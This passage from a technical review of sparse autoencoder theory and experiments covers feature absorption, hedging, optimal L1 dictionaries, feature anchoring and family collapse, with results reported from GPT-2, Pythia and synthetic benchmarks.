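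Each end of the interval rules out one way of lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For the upper end, suppose we subtract a small multiple ε of B's activation from A's, and add ε times A's direction to B's direction to compensate. In units of ε times B's average activation, A's penalty falls by 1. B's penalty rises by cos θ, because rescaling its longer direction to length 1 increases its activation.

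If B sometimes fires while A is off, the subtraction would make A's activation negative on those inputs. Raising A by a constant on every input prevents this, and the offset can cancel the constant in the reconstruction, but the extra activation adds a penalty as large as the highest r_B among the inputs where B fires without A. Subtraction therefore lowers the loss only if this highest r_B is less than 1 − cos θ.

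The lower end concerns the opposite change, in which A takes on some of B's activation. This raises the penalty by 1 − cos θ. But if B is always on when A is off, A is never zero after the change, so its activation can fall by a constant on every input. This reduces the penalty by the lowest r_B, so the change lowers the loss if the lowest r_B exceeds 1 − cos θ.

For example, suppose each latent is on for 60 percent of inputs, at least one is always on, and their strengths range from 0.5 to 1.5 with an average of 1. While A is off, r_B ranges from 0.83 to 2.5, so the pair fails if the cosine between the directions is above 0.17. Latents aligned this closely explain much of the same data, and mixing them lowers the penalty.

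### Why a parent and its child fail

In the earlier toy data, the parent feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, always with the parent. When a pure parent latent is off, the child's latent is off too, so its range is the single value 0. The pair then passes the test only if 1 − cos θ is 0, which means the two directions are identical.

| Latents A and B | r_B while A is off | r_A while B is off | Cosines that pass |
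|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, on 25% and 5% of inputs | 0 to 20 | 0 to 4 | all |
| Pure parent and child | 0 only | 0 to 4 | 1 only |
| Absorbed parent and child | 0 to 20 | 0 to 5 | all |

Subtraction carries no extra penalty in the nested case, because the child never fires while the parent's latent is off. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, δ measures how much is subtracted.

Absorption passes the test because it makes the latents mutually exclusive. The parent's latent fires on 20 percent of inputs and the child's on another 5 percent, so each covers its full range while the other is off. Feature splitting also makes latents mutually exclusive. For example, a latent for letters in base64 and a latent for digits in base64 never fire together, and ordinary text activates neither.

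The pairwise test rejects nested pairs but can pass nearly nested ones, because the upper end of the interval is a maximum and a single input on which the child fires without the parent can be enough. This may partly explain why Dorrell found no failing pairs in a GPT-2 autoencoder on text like its training data.

Absorption can still occur when features are only nearly nested, as Chanin and colleagues showed with looser toy data. The test considers only changes that leave the reconstruction intact, but an autoencoder can also become sparser by making a small error on the rare inputs where the child occurs without the parent. As the weight of the sparsity penalty approaches zero, that error adds more to the loss than the extra sparsity removes, so the pure dictionary has the lower loss.

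#### The dictionary that replaces the pure one

The test rules out the pure pair but does not identify the best dictionary. Lionel Levine identified it for two features in a research agenda on the geometry of superposition. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports Levine's proof that the optimum has one latent along the parent's direction and one along the sum of the parent and child directions, scaled to length 1. In the toy data these are u and (u + v)/√2, which form the fully absorbed dictionary.

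The theorem assumes exact coding, meaning that each input gets the best possible activations, as Dorrell does. For two perpendicular features with fixed strengths, this assumption is no real restriction, because a one-layer encoder can produce the absorbed code. The step from two features to thousands is a larger concern, because, as Plascencia points out, an autoencoder trained on many features may behave differently from this benchmark.

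#### When the child has no latent

A narrower dictionary that leaves the child out can still mix it into the parent's direction. Dorrell derives a related condition for features that have no latent and appear only in the reconstruction error. An optimal dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each latent is off. But if it has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador", the "dog" direction must include some of "labrador", even if the two are perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues had already found this effect, called hedging, in toy autoencoders.

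In a looser hierarchy, "yellow" might reach full strength only in daytime but be weakly present at other times. Leaving "yellow" out then makes a "daytime" latent unstable only if the two features' directions point partly away from each other.

Under this objective, a parent feature with a strictly nested child has no pure latent at any dictionary width. The parent's latent has an impure direction if the child has no latent of its own, and otherwise it fails to fire on some inputs that contain the parent feature.

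### Features that can stay pure

Any number of independent features with perpendicular directions can pass the test, however often each is present. Every 1 − cos θ equals 1 when the directions are perpendicular. Every rⱼ averages 1 over all inputs by definition, and if the other features are independent of feature i, their averages remain 1 on the inputs where i is absent. These averages therefore equal the values of 1 − cos θ, and an average always lies in the convex hull.

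In superposition, features can lie at other angles, which require a wider range. A feature that is present at strength 1 on a fraction p of inputs has an r of either 0 or 1/p. If p is at most one half, the range of r includes everything from 0 to 2, and independent features pass at every angle. Dorrell stresses that the ranges matter more here than the correlations. Two strongly correlated features can still pass, as long as each sometimes reaches its extremes while the other is off.

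Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also pass. Suppose some inputs belong to no category, and category j is present on a fraction pⱼ of inputs. The exact condition for each category i is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ (1 − cos θᵢⱼ) ≤ 1

Perpendicular directions always satisfy this condition, because the frequencies of the other categories sum to less than 1. If those frequencies sum to at most one half, every arrangement of directions satisfies it.

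The inputs without a category are essential. If a property has three equally common colours and one is always present, each pair of pure colour latents passes the two-latent test, but the three together fail. The offset can supply the average of the three colours, so each latent supplies only the difference between its own colour and that average, which lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.82 per input.

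Each latent still fires on exactly the right inputs, but its direction is no longer pure. The "red" latent contributes 0.82 of red and −0.41 each of green and blue, so using it to strengthen red would also suppress the other colours. Neither nesting nor a surplus of latents causes this impurity.

Dorrell also gives a guarantee for features that can overlap but sometimes occur alone. If their directions are perpendicular, their strengths are fixed and some inputs contain no feature, they pass when, for each feature, the frequencies of all the others add up to at most 1. This limits inputs to about one active feature on average, whereas language-model dictionaries often have dozens. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so dictionaries with more active latents may still pass.

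#### Passing is not enough

Passing the main test is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to have the lowest loss. It rules out certain small improvements, but a very different dictionary may still have a lower loss.

If the data contain a single feature, present at strength 1 on 70 percent of inputs, no other feature can make a pure latent for it fail, and small changes to the latent's activation do not help. But the offset could supply the feature on every input, and a latent in the opposite direction could remove it from the 30 percent that lack it. This lowers the average penalty from 0.70 to 0.30, with a latent that detects the absence of the concept.

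If such a frequent feature also varies in strength, the optimum generally uses two latents with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. Researchers have found such pairs in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2. Allowing negative activations removes these pairs, because one latent can then represent values on both sides of the median.

### With unlimited room

All these results hold for a dictionary of any width, but a wider dictionary allows more alternatives. Suppose two latents with different directions reconstruct an input together. Their activations add up to more than the length of the reconstructed vector, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A single latent in the direction of the reconstruction produces the same vector with an activation equal to that length, so its sparsity penalty is always lower.

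With enough latents, the process ends only when every input uses at most one. Inputs that differ only in strength can share a latent because they lie on the same ray from the offset, so the optimal dictionary in the wide limit needs one latent per ray. Gao and colleagues had described an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input, and Dorrell shows that the L1 objective leads to this kind of solution.

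The rays start at the offset. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. If more than half of the inputs share one activation vector, the geometric median is that vector. At larger weights, inputs close to the offset need no latent.

Dorrell tested this on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. A dictionary with 30 available latents used only four, one for each arm.

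#### How to tell whether another latent would help

Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding latents would help. If the penalty weight is 2λ, adding a latent can lower the loss when the reconstruction error on at least one input has norm greater than λ. If no input has an error that large and the dictionary is already a local optimum, no dictionary of any width can achieve a lower loss.

This test implies that any ordinary dictionary that uses several latents per input could lower its loss by being wider. The L1 penalty shrinks activations, which leaves an error of λ along the direction of each active latent. If n perpendicular latents are active, the total error has length at least √n·λ. One active latent can meet the test's limit, but two exceed it, and 40 give an error of more than 6λ.

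The number of latents needed depends on how the features combine:

| Features, each with fixed strength | Rays from an offset of zero |
|---|---|
| A parent and a strictly nested child | 2 |
| Two features that combine freely | 3 |
| Three features that combine freely | 7 |
| Ten features that combine freely | 1,023 |

If strengths vary independently, nearly every mixture has its own ratio and therefore its own ray. The dictionary can then keep splitting until it has about one latent per input.

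For the nested pair, by contrast, the absorbed dictionary already has a latent for each of the two rays, so adding more latents cannot undo absorption.

### When the sparsest dictionary is also pure

These results suggest two main conditions for purity and L1 sparsity to coincide: no feature occurs only when another does, and the dictionary has no spare latents for combinations of features. The smallest example has two perpendicular features, u and v, of fixed strength, with a low penalty weight and an offset of zero. Each entry gives the directions of the best latents before scaling to length 1.

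| Data | Two latents available | Three latents available |
|---|---|---|
| u and v occur separately and together | u, v | u, v, u + v |
| v occurs only with u | u, u + v | u, u + v (one unused) |

Only the upper-left dictionary is pure. In the upper-right dictionary, the third latent fires in place of the "u" and "v" latents on inputs that contain both features.

Matching the number of latents to the number of features would not be enough in practice to prevent composed latents. As Till argued, a latent for a common combination can reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature. A dictionary can therefore have width to spare for composed latents even while it omits many real features. Each feature must also sometimes be absent, as the colour example shows, because otherwise the offset can make its direction impure.

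Language probably violates both main conditions, since its concepts form many hierarchies and differ enormously in frequency. But strict nesting is an extreme case. If exceptions to it are common and strengths vary, the pure dictionary may come close to the optimum at a low penalty weight, and the damage becomes a matter of degree.

The result for the limit of large width also depends on a penalty that falls with every reduction in activation. A TopK autoencoder with a large k has no such penalty, which is consistent with the stable latents that Peng and colleagues found when they raised width and L0 together.

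### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

Removing the sparsity penalty would remove this reward for combinations, but also the reason to prefer the true directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loss that contains only reconstruction error, where sparsity comes from the activation function, such as ReLU or TopK.

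The theory starts from features so rare that an input almost never contains two. The loss then depends almost entirely on how well the autoencoder reconstructs each feature by itself. If the true features' directions barely overlap, a dictionary of those features reconstructs each one almost perfectly, so recovering them is one of the best solutions.

Any dictionary that reconstructs each isolated feature exactly also has zero loss under this approximation. For two perpendicular features u and v, the dictionary's axes could be turned by 45 degrees, with latents along (u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. Each feature activates two of these latents, which together reconstruct it exactly. In an experiment with four known features, Tang and colleagues trained a dictionary to almost zero loss, but none of its directions matched any of the features.

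An L1 penalty would favour the true directions here, and a limit of one active latent would rule out the rotated ones. So this failure comes from too weak a constraint on sparsity, whereas absorption is caused by optimising for sparsity.

Assuming that each input has only one active feature also makes recovery much easier, because there are no combinations of features for a latent to represent and a parent never occurs together with its child. Features that never overlap are mutually exclusive, so they also pass Dorrell's test.

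The approximation is weaker than the stated limit suggests. If all features are equally common and the average number per input is *a*, the theorem bounds the approximation error by *a*² times the largest squared reconstruction error. Tang and colleagues allow *a* as high as 1, where the bound gives no useful information. At *a* = 0.1 the bound is a hundred times tighter, but about 90 percent of inputs contain no features.

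#### Absorption as a place where training can stop

Tang and colleagues explain absorption through partial minima. At a partial minimum, changing the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing the encoder alone while every latent keeps firing on the same features. Changing both together might still lower it.

Their smallest example has two features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and outputs half of each, and the other never fires. The loss is 1, while a pure dictionary would have a loss of 0. Neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve by itself under these rules, so training can get stuck.

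They then show how a hierarchy can lead to absorption. If a single latent can fire on four dog breeds, some encoder can give one breed, such as the border collie, its own latent while the original latent fires on only the other three. They prove that such patterns, in which one latent covers several features, also have partial minima.

In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, the absorbed dictionaries reconstructed everything perfectly and had the lowest loss, so better optimisation would lead to absorption. The partial minima of Tang and colleagues have positive reconstruction error, so better optimisation could escape them. Tang and colleagues found that restarting dead latents lowered the loss on a Llama model, but a lower loss does not show that absorption decreased.

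The two theories also describe different hierarchies. For Tang and colleagues, "dog" is the group of breed features and has no direction of its own. If it had one, every border collie input would have at least two active features, and their approximation discards such inputs. Their theorem therefore cannot explain why an autoencoder omits a separate parent direction that is present in the activation vector, as happened in the experiment on "short".

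#### Fixing some directions in advance

To narrow down the possible solutions, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring. It starts from a set of k known directions and assigns one latent to each. For every assigned latent, with encoder vector e, decoder direction d and known direction t, training adds

λ_anchor (‖e − t‖² + ‖d − t‖²)

to the loss. The remaining latents train as usual.

The team tested this on artificial data with 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, using 16,000 latents and 100 anchors. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to at least one encoder direction was above 0.95. The scores exclude the anchored features.

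| Autoencoder | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

Anchoring produced small gains, and the designs that had failed without it still failed. The average best similarity for ReLU rose only from 0.205 to 0.246. A separate comparison in the paper gives an anchored ReLU autoencoder of the same size 85.5 percent recovery and an average best similarity of 0.292. Those two figures can't both be right, because if 85.5 percent of the matches were above 0.95, the average would be above 0.81.

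The benchmark is also far from the conditions the theory covers. Each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, so an input contains ten features on average. Because the features are independent, the benchmark does not test whether anchoring reduces absorption.

The arithmetic of the nested toy data suggests that it would, at least for an anchored parent. Absorbing an amount δ changes the parent's encoder from u to u − δv, which adds λ_anchor·δ² to the loss, while the sparsity penalty initially falls by 0.05λδ. The best δ is therefore about 0.025 times λ/λ_anchor, which is negligible when the anchor weight is much larger than the sparsity weight.

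Finding a pure anchor is harder. For real data, Tang and colleagues use the average activation vector of a labelled group. In the toy data, the average over all inputs with the parent is u + 0.2v, because a fifth of them also contain the child, so the anchor would mix in the child much as a hedging latent does.

They tried this on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet pictures, using the averages of 30 classes as anchors. The share of class averages recovered rose from 0 to about 24 percent, and the average best similarity for TopK rose from 0.517 to 0.851. TopK and BatchTopK both recovered exactly 24.13 percent. The identical scores may mean that many matches came from the anchored latents themselves, since similar classes have similar averages.

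Labels for a concept are enough to train a linear probe, so anchoring a few known concepts is most useful if it also improves the latents for unknown ones. Results on the artificial data give modest evidence that it does.

### Concepts that no latent can represent

A concept can also be missing because of a limit of the encoder. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs that have it, and ask whether any choice of encoder weights could make a latent fire on exactly those inputs. Their theorems cover only what is possible, so they don't show what training would find.

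A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can represent a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activation vectors from all the others. For a finite set of inputs, this boundary exists when the convex hulls of the two groups of vectors do not touch.

The concept "exactly one of u and v" fails this condition. It contains the vectors u and v, whose midpoint is (u + v)/2. The vectors outside the concept, 0 and u + v, have the same midpoint, so no flat boundary can separate the two groups.

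Several latents together can sometimes represent a concept that a single latent cannot. If the concept counts as present only when all the chosen latents fire, no vector outside the concept may lie in its hull, which is a weaker condition than for a single latent. For example, two latents can represent "exactly one of u and v" if one fires when the two strengths add up to more than 0.5 and the other fires when they add up to less than 1.5. In a two-dimensional test with a concept surrounded by others, F1 was 0.405 with one trained latent and 0.887 with seven combined.

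Other concepts cannot be represented by any number of ReLU latents combined in this way. Suppose a network represents temperature along a line, with "mild" between "cold" and "hot". Latents that all fire on both extremes must also fire in the middle, so they cannot represent "extreme temperature" without including mild temperatures.

For a parent and child, however, the encoder can represent both concepts with one latent each. In the toy data, one boundary can separate u and u + v from 0, and another can separate u + v from u and 0. As Zhang and colleagues note, this pure pair is less sparse.

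The same geometry limits the composed latents that ideal dictionary learning would favour. If strengths vary, an input might contain u and v each at half strength, giving the vector (u + v)/2. This is the midpoint of u and v, so a ReLU latent that fires on it must also fire on u alone or v alone, or both. A ReLU encoder therefore can't always give each mixture a latent that fires only on that mixture, even if the dictionary has room.

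These particular limits do not apply to TopK encoders, because whether a latent fires depends on other latents' scores as well as its own boundary. In the TopK autoencoders that Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined, when a parent latent failed to fire on an input where it should have, it usually had a positive score, but other latents scored higher.

With ReLU encoders, the geometry of the activations can prevent absorption. An absorbed "bird" latent must fire on other birds but not on robins, which is easy if robins have their own direction. But if the robin activation vectors lie among those of the other birds, any ReLU latent that fires on all the others must also fire on robins.

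## Whether trained autoencoders reach the predicted optimum (2026)

The theorems on nested features describe the best possible dictionary, with the best possible activations for every input. A real autoencoder computes its activations with a one-layer encoder, and training may not reach this optimum. Three studies from 2026 compared trained autoencoders with theoretical predictions, and their results differ sharply.

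### A GPT-2 dictionary with no nested pairs

In an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does. Dorrell checked this on a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the web page dataset on which the autoencoder was trained. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 percent of these tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated this condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again with no violations. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents also found none.

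Another measurement agrees with the theory. At an optimum, the L1 penalty leaves a fixed amount of error along the direction of each active latent. The training settings imply a median error of 2.32, and the measured median was 2.38.

To show that the test can fail, Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to layers it had not trained on.

| Layer of GPT-2 | Variance left unexplained | Failing pairs |
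|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Every failing pair was a strict hierarchy, usually because one latent fired almost everywhere on the wrong layer. At layer 6, that latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 failures. At layer 8, it fired on at most 38 percent of tokens at any of the first 40 positions in a text, but at layer 6 it fired on every token at those positions. Other latents that fired only near the start of a text therefore fired only on tokens where the parent also fired.

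Failures also occurred on French, German and code, but not on English Wikipedia. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" never fires without it. On English text, the child latents in such pairs almost always fire without the parent, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129.

A dictionary that has lost its nested pairs during training should show this pattern. Absorption and splitting replace a hierarchy with latents that exclude one another, but training adjusts the encoders to do this only on the training data. On unfamiliar data, one latent's activations can still fall entirely within another's. The failing pairs are accidental and don't reveal real hierarchies, such as dog and labrador, that the autoencoder had absorbed.

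The clean result on English is also easy to get. Dorrell notes that a pair may need only one token on which the child fires without its parent. A latent that fires on 0.5 percent of tokens has an average activation across all tokens of about 1/200 of its typical strength when it fires. If its direction is perpendicular to the parent's, it passes by firing once without the parent at that average level, even if it fires with the parent the other 324 times out of 325. Unrelated latents would also pass, so the test rules out strict nesting but doesn't show whether the latents match the network's features.

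### 256 known features, none of the dictionaries recovered

Checking whether latents match features requires data with known features. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks when an L1 dictionary recovers the true directions of correlated features and when it merges features that occur together. Levine's related research agenda contains a detailed plan for an experiment on nested features, and Plascencia carried out part of it.

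The data has 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The features form 128 possible parent-child pairs, and a setting γ, from 0 to 1, determines the share that are nested, meaning that the child can occur only with its parent. An ordinary feature is present on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. When no pairs are nested, an input contains eight features on average. The autoencoders have a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no output offset.

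The plan defines the two main outcomes by the directions of the latents:

- **Recovery:** each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the feature's direction.
- **Merging:** some latent's direction lies within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two feature directions. Both weights are at least 0.1, and the latent's similarity to each feature is at most 0.9.

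In the earlier toy model, the absorbed child latent (u + v)/√2 would count as a merge because its similarity to each feature is 0.71.

The full plan covers 165 combinations of γ, penalty weight and dictionary width. Each of the 200,000 training updates uses all 262,144 training inputs, which is slow, so Plascencia ran ten combinations with 20 random starting points each. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. The following five combinations show the range; the numbers of active latents and features come from the reported densities.

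| Share of pairs nested (γ) | Penalty weight | Latents | Median best similarity | Active latents per input | True features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 123 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 80 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 115 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 120 | 6.1 |

Reconstruction error was roughly 0.1 percent of the signal or less, but the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for the closest of 256 random directions. Training had therefore moved the latents towards the features, but not close to them. In the best combination, only 3.6 percent of features had their own latent by the 0.95 standard. Plascencia calls this a "diffuse phase".

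#### More training and a faster optimiser

Too little training doesn't explain the result. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the combination with the highest median similarity, the median rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training, which uses a random batch of 4,096 inputs for each update, reached 0.739 and ran about 64 times faster.

That speed allowed 3,300 further runs covering all 165 combinations. Again, none recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the others had enough. Across the whole grid, the largest average share of features with their own latent was 4.6 percent.

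#### Nesting and rarity

Nesting made almost no difference to recovery. The best combination without nested pairs matched 4.6 percent of features, and the best with every pair nested matched 4.5 percent. Since recovery failed even for independent features, nesting cannot be the main obstacle. The experiment is also a poor test of absorption, which requires a latent for the parent feature.

The comparison is also confounded, because nesting a pair makes its child 32 times rarer. The child then occurs on only one input in 1,024, or about 256 of the training inputs, so there is less to gain from merging. Nesting also lowers the average number of features per input from eight to about four. Plascencia proposes a control that keeps the child's frequency fixed, but has not yet run it.

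### When one latent replaces a family

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a closer match between theory and training. However, it uses "absorption" for the reverse case mentioned earlier, in which one latent for a family such as fruit replaces the latents for its members. "Collapse" is a clearer word for this.

In the model, every family has a shared direction v of length 1. Each member's direction is v + αr, where r has length 1, belongs to that member alone, and is perpendicular to everything else. The member's individual part, αr, therefore has size α. If k members are present, the input is kv plus their individual parts. The sparsity penalty is L0, adding λ for each active latent.

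| Code | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per member | k | 0 | λk |
| One latent for the family | 1 | α²k | λ + α²k |

The costs are equal at

λc = α²k/(k − 1)

and above this boundary the family latent is cheaper. With α = 0.5 and three members present, λc is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the separate latents cost 0.90 and the family latent 1.05. At λ = 0.5, they cost 1.50 and 1.25.

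If only one member is present, the family latent never gives a lower loss, because both codes use one latent and only the member's own latent reconstructs the input exactly. The boundary therefore matters only where an activation vector represents several members at once, which the vector for a single word such as "apple" may not do. The shared direction also never occurs without a member, so the data has no equivalent of "snake", the S-word without its own child feature in the earlier example. The boundary does not predict when a parent's latent develops gaps.

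Matryoshka training can even have opposite effects under the two meanings. Zhang and colleagues argue that it lowers the boundary to α² if the smallest inner dictionary learns the shared direction, so collapse in the example would begin at λ = 0.25 instead of 0.375. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but they measured gaps in the parent's latent, so the two results don't conflict.

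#### From the formula to trained dictionaries

In artificial data, the point at which the family latent gave a lower loss on half of the relevant inputs was within 5.3 percent of the prediction in all 30 settings. This check compares the losses of two fixed codes without training an autoencoder, so it mainly confirms the algebra. The team also trained TopK autoencoders in 16 settings. In 12 of them, the autoencoder switched from separate latents to a family latent within one active latent of the predicted limit. The other four all had families of 16, and their dictionaries kept both a family latent and latents for individual parts.

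The first test on a real language model failed. Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to a measure for 50 families of nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. They estimated a boundary for each family and counted how often its members had the same strongest latent. Families with higher boundaries should collapse less, so the theory predicted a negative correlation. The team required −0.6 or lower but found +0.41. They attribute this largely to family size, which affects how often members share a latent by chance. They had also used family size in place of k, the number of members present at once, when estimating the boundary.

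The team then used these families to develop another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction and its members' directions. On families not used to choose the measure, its correlation with the estimated boundary was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce this. Testing on new families makes the result more convincing, but the two layers use different definitions of the shared direction. The test also compares families within a dictionary of fixed sparsity, while the boundary predicts what happens as the penalty for each active latent changes. The result is therefore stronger evidence that family structure shapes the dictionary than it is for the formula.

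An intervention also failed to distinguish the roles of parent and child. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations made the model favour the category's name slightly more, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect.

### What a one-layer encoder can compute

The feature directions were perpendicular in the four-feature toy model and the artificial *HiPACE* data, whereas 256 features in 64 dimensions must overlap. Plascencia lists this overlap as one possible reason for the diffuse result, along with the plain L1 design and the strict definitions. The difference from the two-feature theorem could also come from the learned encoder, the larger number of features, the finite training set or the path that training took.

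The encoder probably matters a great deal. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the "amortization gap", which is how much worse a fixed encoder's activations are than the best ones for each input. With a one-layer encoder, the gap generally remains when directions overlap, as they do here.

The features themselves may well be recoverable. According to a classical result that Levine reviews, when s of m features are active and their directions are random and known, exact recovery is possible once the number of dimensions exceeds some multiple of s log(m/s). Here s log(m/s) is 8 × ln(256/8), or about 28, and the data has 64 dimensions. This is only a rough indication, because the result does not specify the multiple and an autoencoder must also learn the directions.

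The trained encoders did not find the best activations for their own dictionaries. They averaged 75 to 123 active latents, but in 64 dimensions the best L1 code never needs more than 64. With more than that, some activations can fall to zero while others adjust, without changing the reconstruction or raising the penalty.

A rough calculation suggests that a pure dictionary would have been a bad choice for these encoders anyway. Take the data without nested pairs. A latent that reads along its feature's true direction also picks up interference from about eight other features, with a typical size of

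√(8 × (7/3)/64) ≈ 0.54

where 7/3 is the average squared strength. The feature's own strength is only 1 to 2. Even if the encoder always knew which features were present, these errors would leave a reconstruction loss of about 0.8 per input. Now take 128 latents that point both ways along the 64 coordinate axes and ignore the features entirely. They reconstruct every input perfectly, and their L1 penalty is only about 0.28 at the largest penalty weight tested.

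So the diffuse dictionaries may be close to the best that a one-layer encoder can do at these settings. Plascencia likewise cautions that the missing merges don't show that training failed to find the lowest loss, since the theorem and the experiment have different objectives.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that, on artificial data, autoencoders levelled off at recovery scores of 0.2 to 0.5, while methods that solve for each input's activations came close to the perfect score of 1. Replacing a trained autoencoder's encoder with such a method, but keeping its dictionary, did not close the gap because the dictionary had adapted to the weak encoder.

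Training with a more flexible encoder can also cause problems. In their large artificial benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more by reducing the number of dimensions. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, then explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction.

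### Crowding, sparsity and strict definitions

That benchmark has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, or 0.04 per dimension, compared with 0.125 in Plascencia's data without nesting. Under these easier conditions, autoencoders partially recover the features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the best design detected known features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the most frequent ones.

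*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that the average similarity between true and learned directions ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, although the autoencoders explained 77 to 95 percent of the variance. TopK did best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first. The two studies used different settings and measures, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning good features.

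None of these results would meet a standard that requires a similarity of 0.95 for every feature. The definition of merging is even stricter, because a merged latent may have a component of only 0.05 outside the plane of its two features, while a recovered latent may have up to 0.31 outside its feature's direction. A latent that combines parent and child but also contains a component of 0.1 from other features would count as neither merged nor recovered. The definition also ignores when latents fire, although researchers use this to detect absorption in language models. Some absorption could therefore be present even if no latents count as merged.

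Dorrell's test has the opposite weakness. Diffuse dictionaries would probably pass it too, because latents that each fire on roughly a quarter to a half of inputs will rarely be nested. The clean GPT-2 result is therefore not enough to rule out a diffuse dictionary. But that autoencoder left 14 percent of the variance unexplained, so its penalty was strong enough to trade a good deal of accuracy for sparsity, whereas the artificial autoencoders lost almost no accuracy.

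A simple further experiment would be to train with a stronger penalty. By the rough calculation above, the true features would have a lower loss than the coordinate axes only once the penalty weight passed about 0.05, five times the largest in the grid. Even that may not be enough, since the median similarity in the runs with half the pairs nested had already dropped from 0.73 to 0.58 as the weight rose from 0.003 to 0.01. Until someone tries it, the diffuse phase is best understood as a result about crowded features and weak penalties, and the theorems on absorption remain untested in that setting.
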